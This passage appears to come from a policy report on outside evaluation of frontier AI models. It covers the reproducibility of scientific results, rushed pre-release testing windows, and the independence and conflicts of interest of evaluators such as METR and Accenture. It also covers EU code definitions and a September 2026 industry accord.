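Experience in other sciences shows why results should be repeated. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe a project that tried to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer biology papers. None of the papers came with a detailed enough protocol, and the project could repeat only 50 of the experiments. The effects it found were on average 85% smaller than the original ones. In psychology, another project repeated 100 studies and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction in only 36%.

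These rates are a poor guide to how often threshold claims are wrong. Journals prefer striking positive results, which tends to inflate published effects. A high score helps an AI developer sell a model, but a low score on a test of dangerous ability lets it avoid costly safeguards. Outside bodies should therefore expect errors in both directions and look hardest for those that understate a dangerous ability.

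### Time, independence and the supply of evaluators

Outside evaluators often don't have enough time to test models thoroughly. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, the same figure as in the EU code. Palisade Research's head of policy told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

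A test this rushed can still reveal a dangerous ability. But it is weak evidence that a model is below the safety threshold, even if its results agree with the developer's, because the evaluators may not have had time to improve their prompts and tools.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a four-day test may lose its access. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU code imposes some of these requirements on the companies that sign it.

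This dependence also affects evaluators who take no money. METR said in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people involved in that evaluation have close personal relationships with company employees. Apart from this free use, METR takes no payment from the companies, and it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's August report, which is some evidence that these ties don't stop it from disagreeing.

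Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more direct commercial interest. In September, Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Another part of Accenture's business promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Whether Accenture or METR would qualify depends on how strictly one reads "dependence". An evaluator that needs a developer's unreleased models to do its work arguably depends on that developer operationally, but excluding all such evaluators would leave nobody to test models before release. Protecting an evaluator's access to models after it publishes an unwelcome result would be more practical.

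A stricter rule would also shrink an already small field. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. The European Commission will face the same problem, because its rules say members of its scientific panel should be independent of every AI provider. Government institutes can help because the companies do not fund them, but they also need specialists and access to models.

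Demand for evaluators is likely to grow. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An auditor could assess those practices by checking whether a company had followed its own procedures, without rerunning any tests. That might reveal a skipped step or a missing approval, but not whether the company's scores were right.
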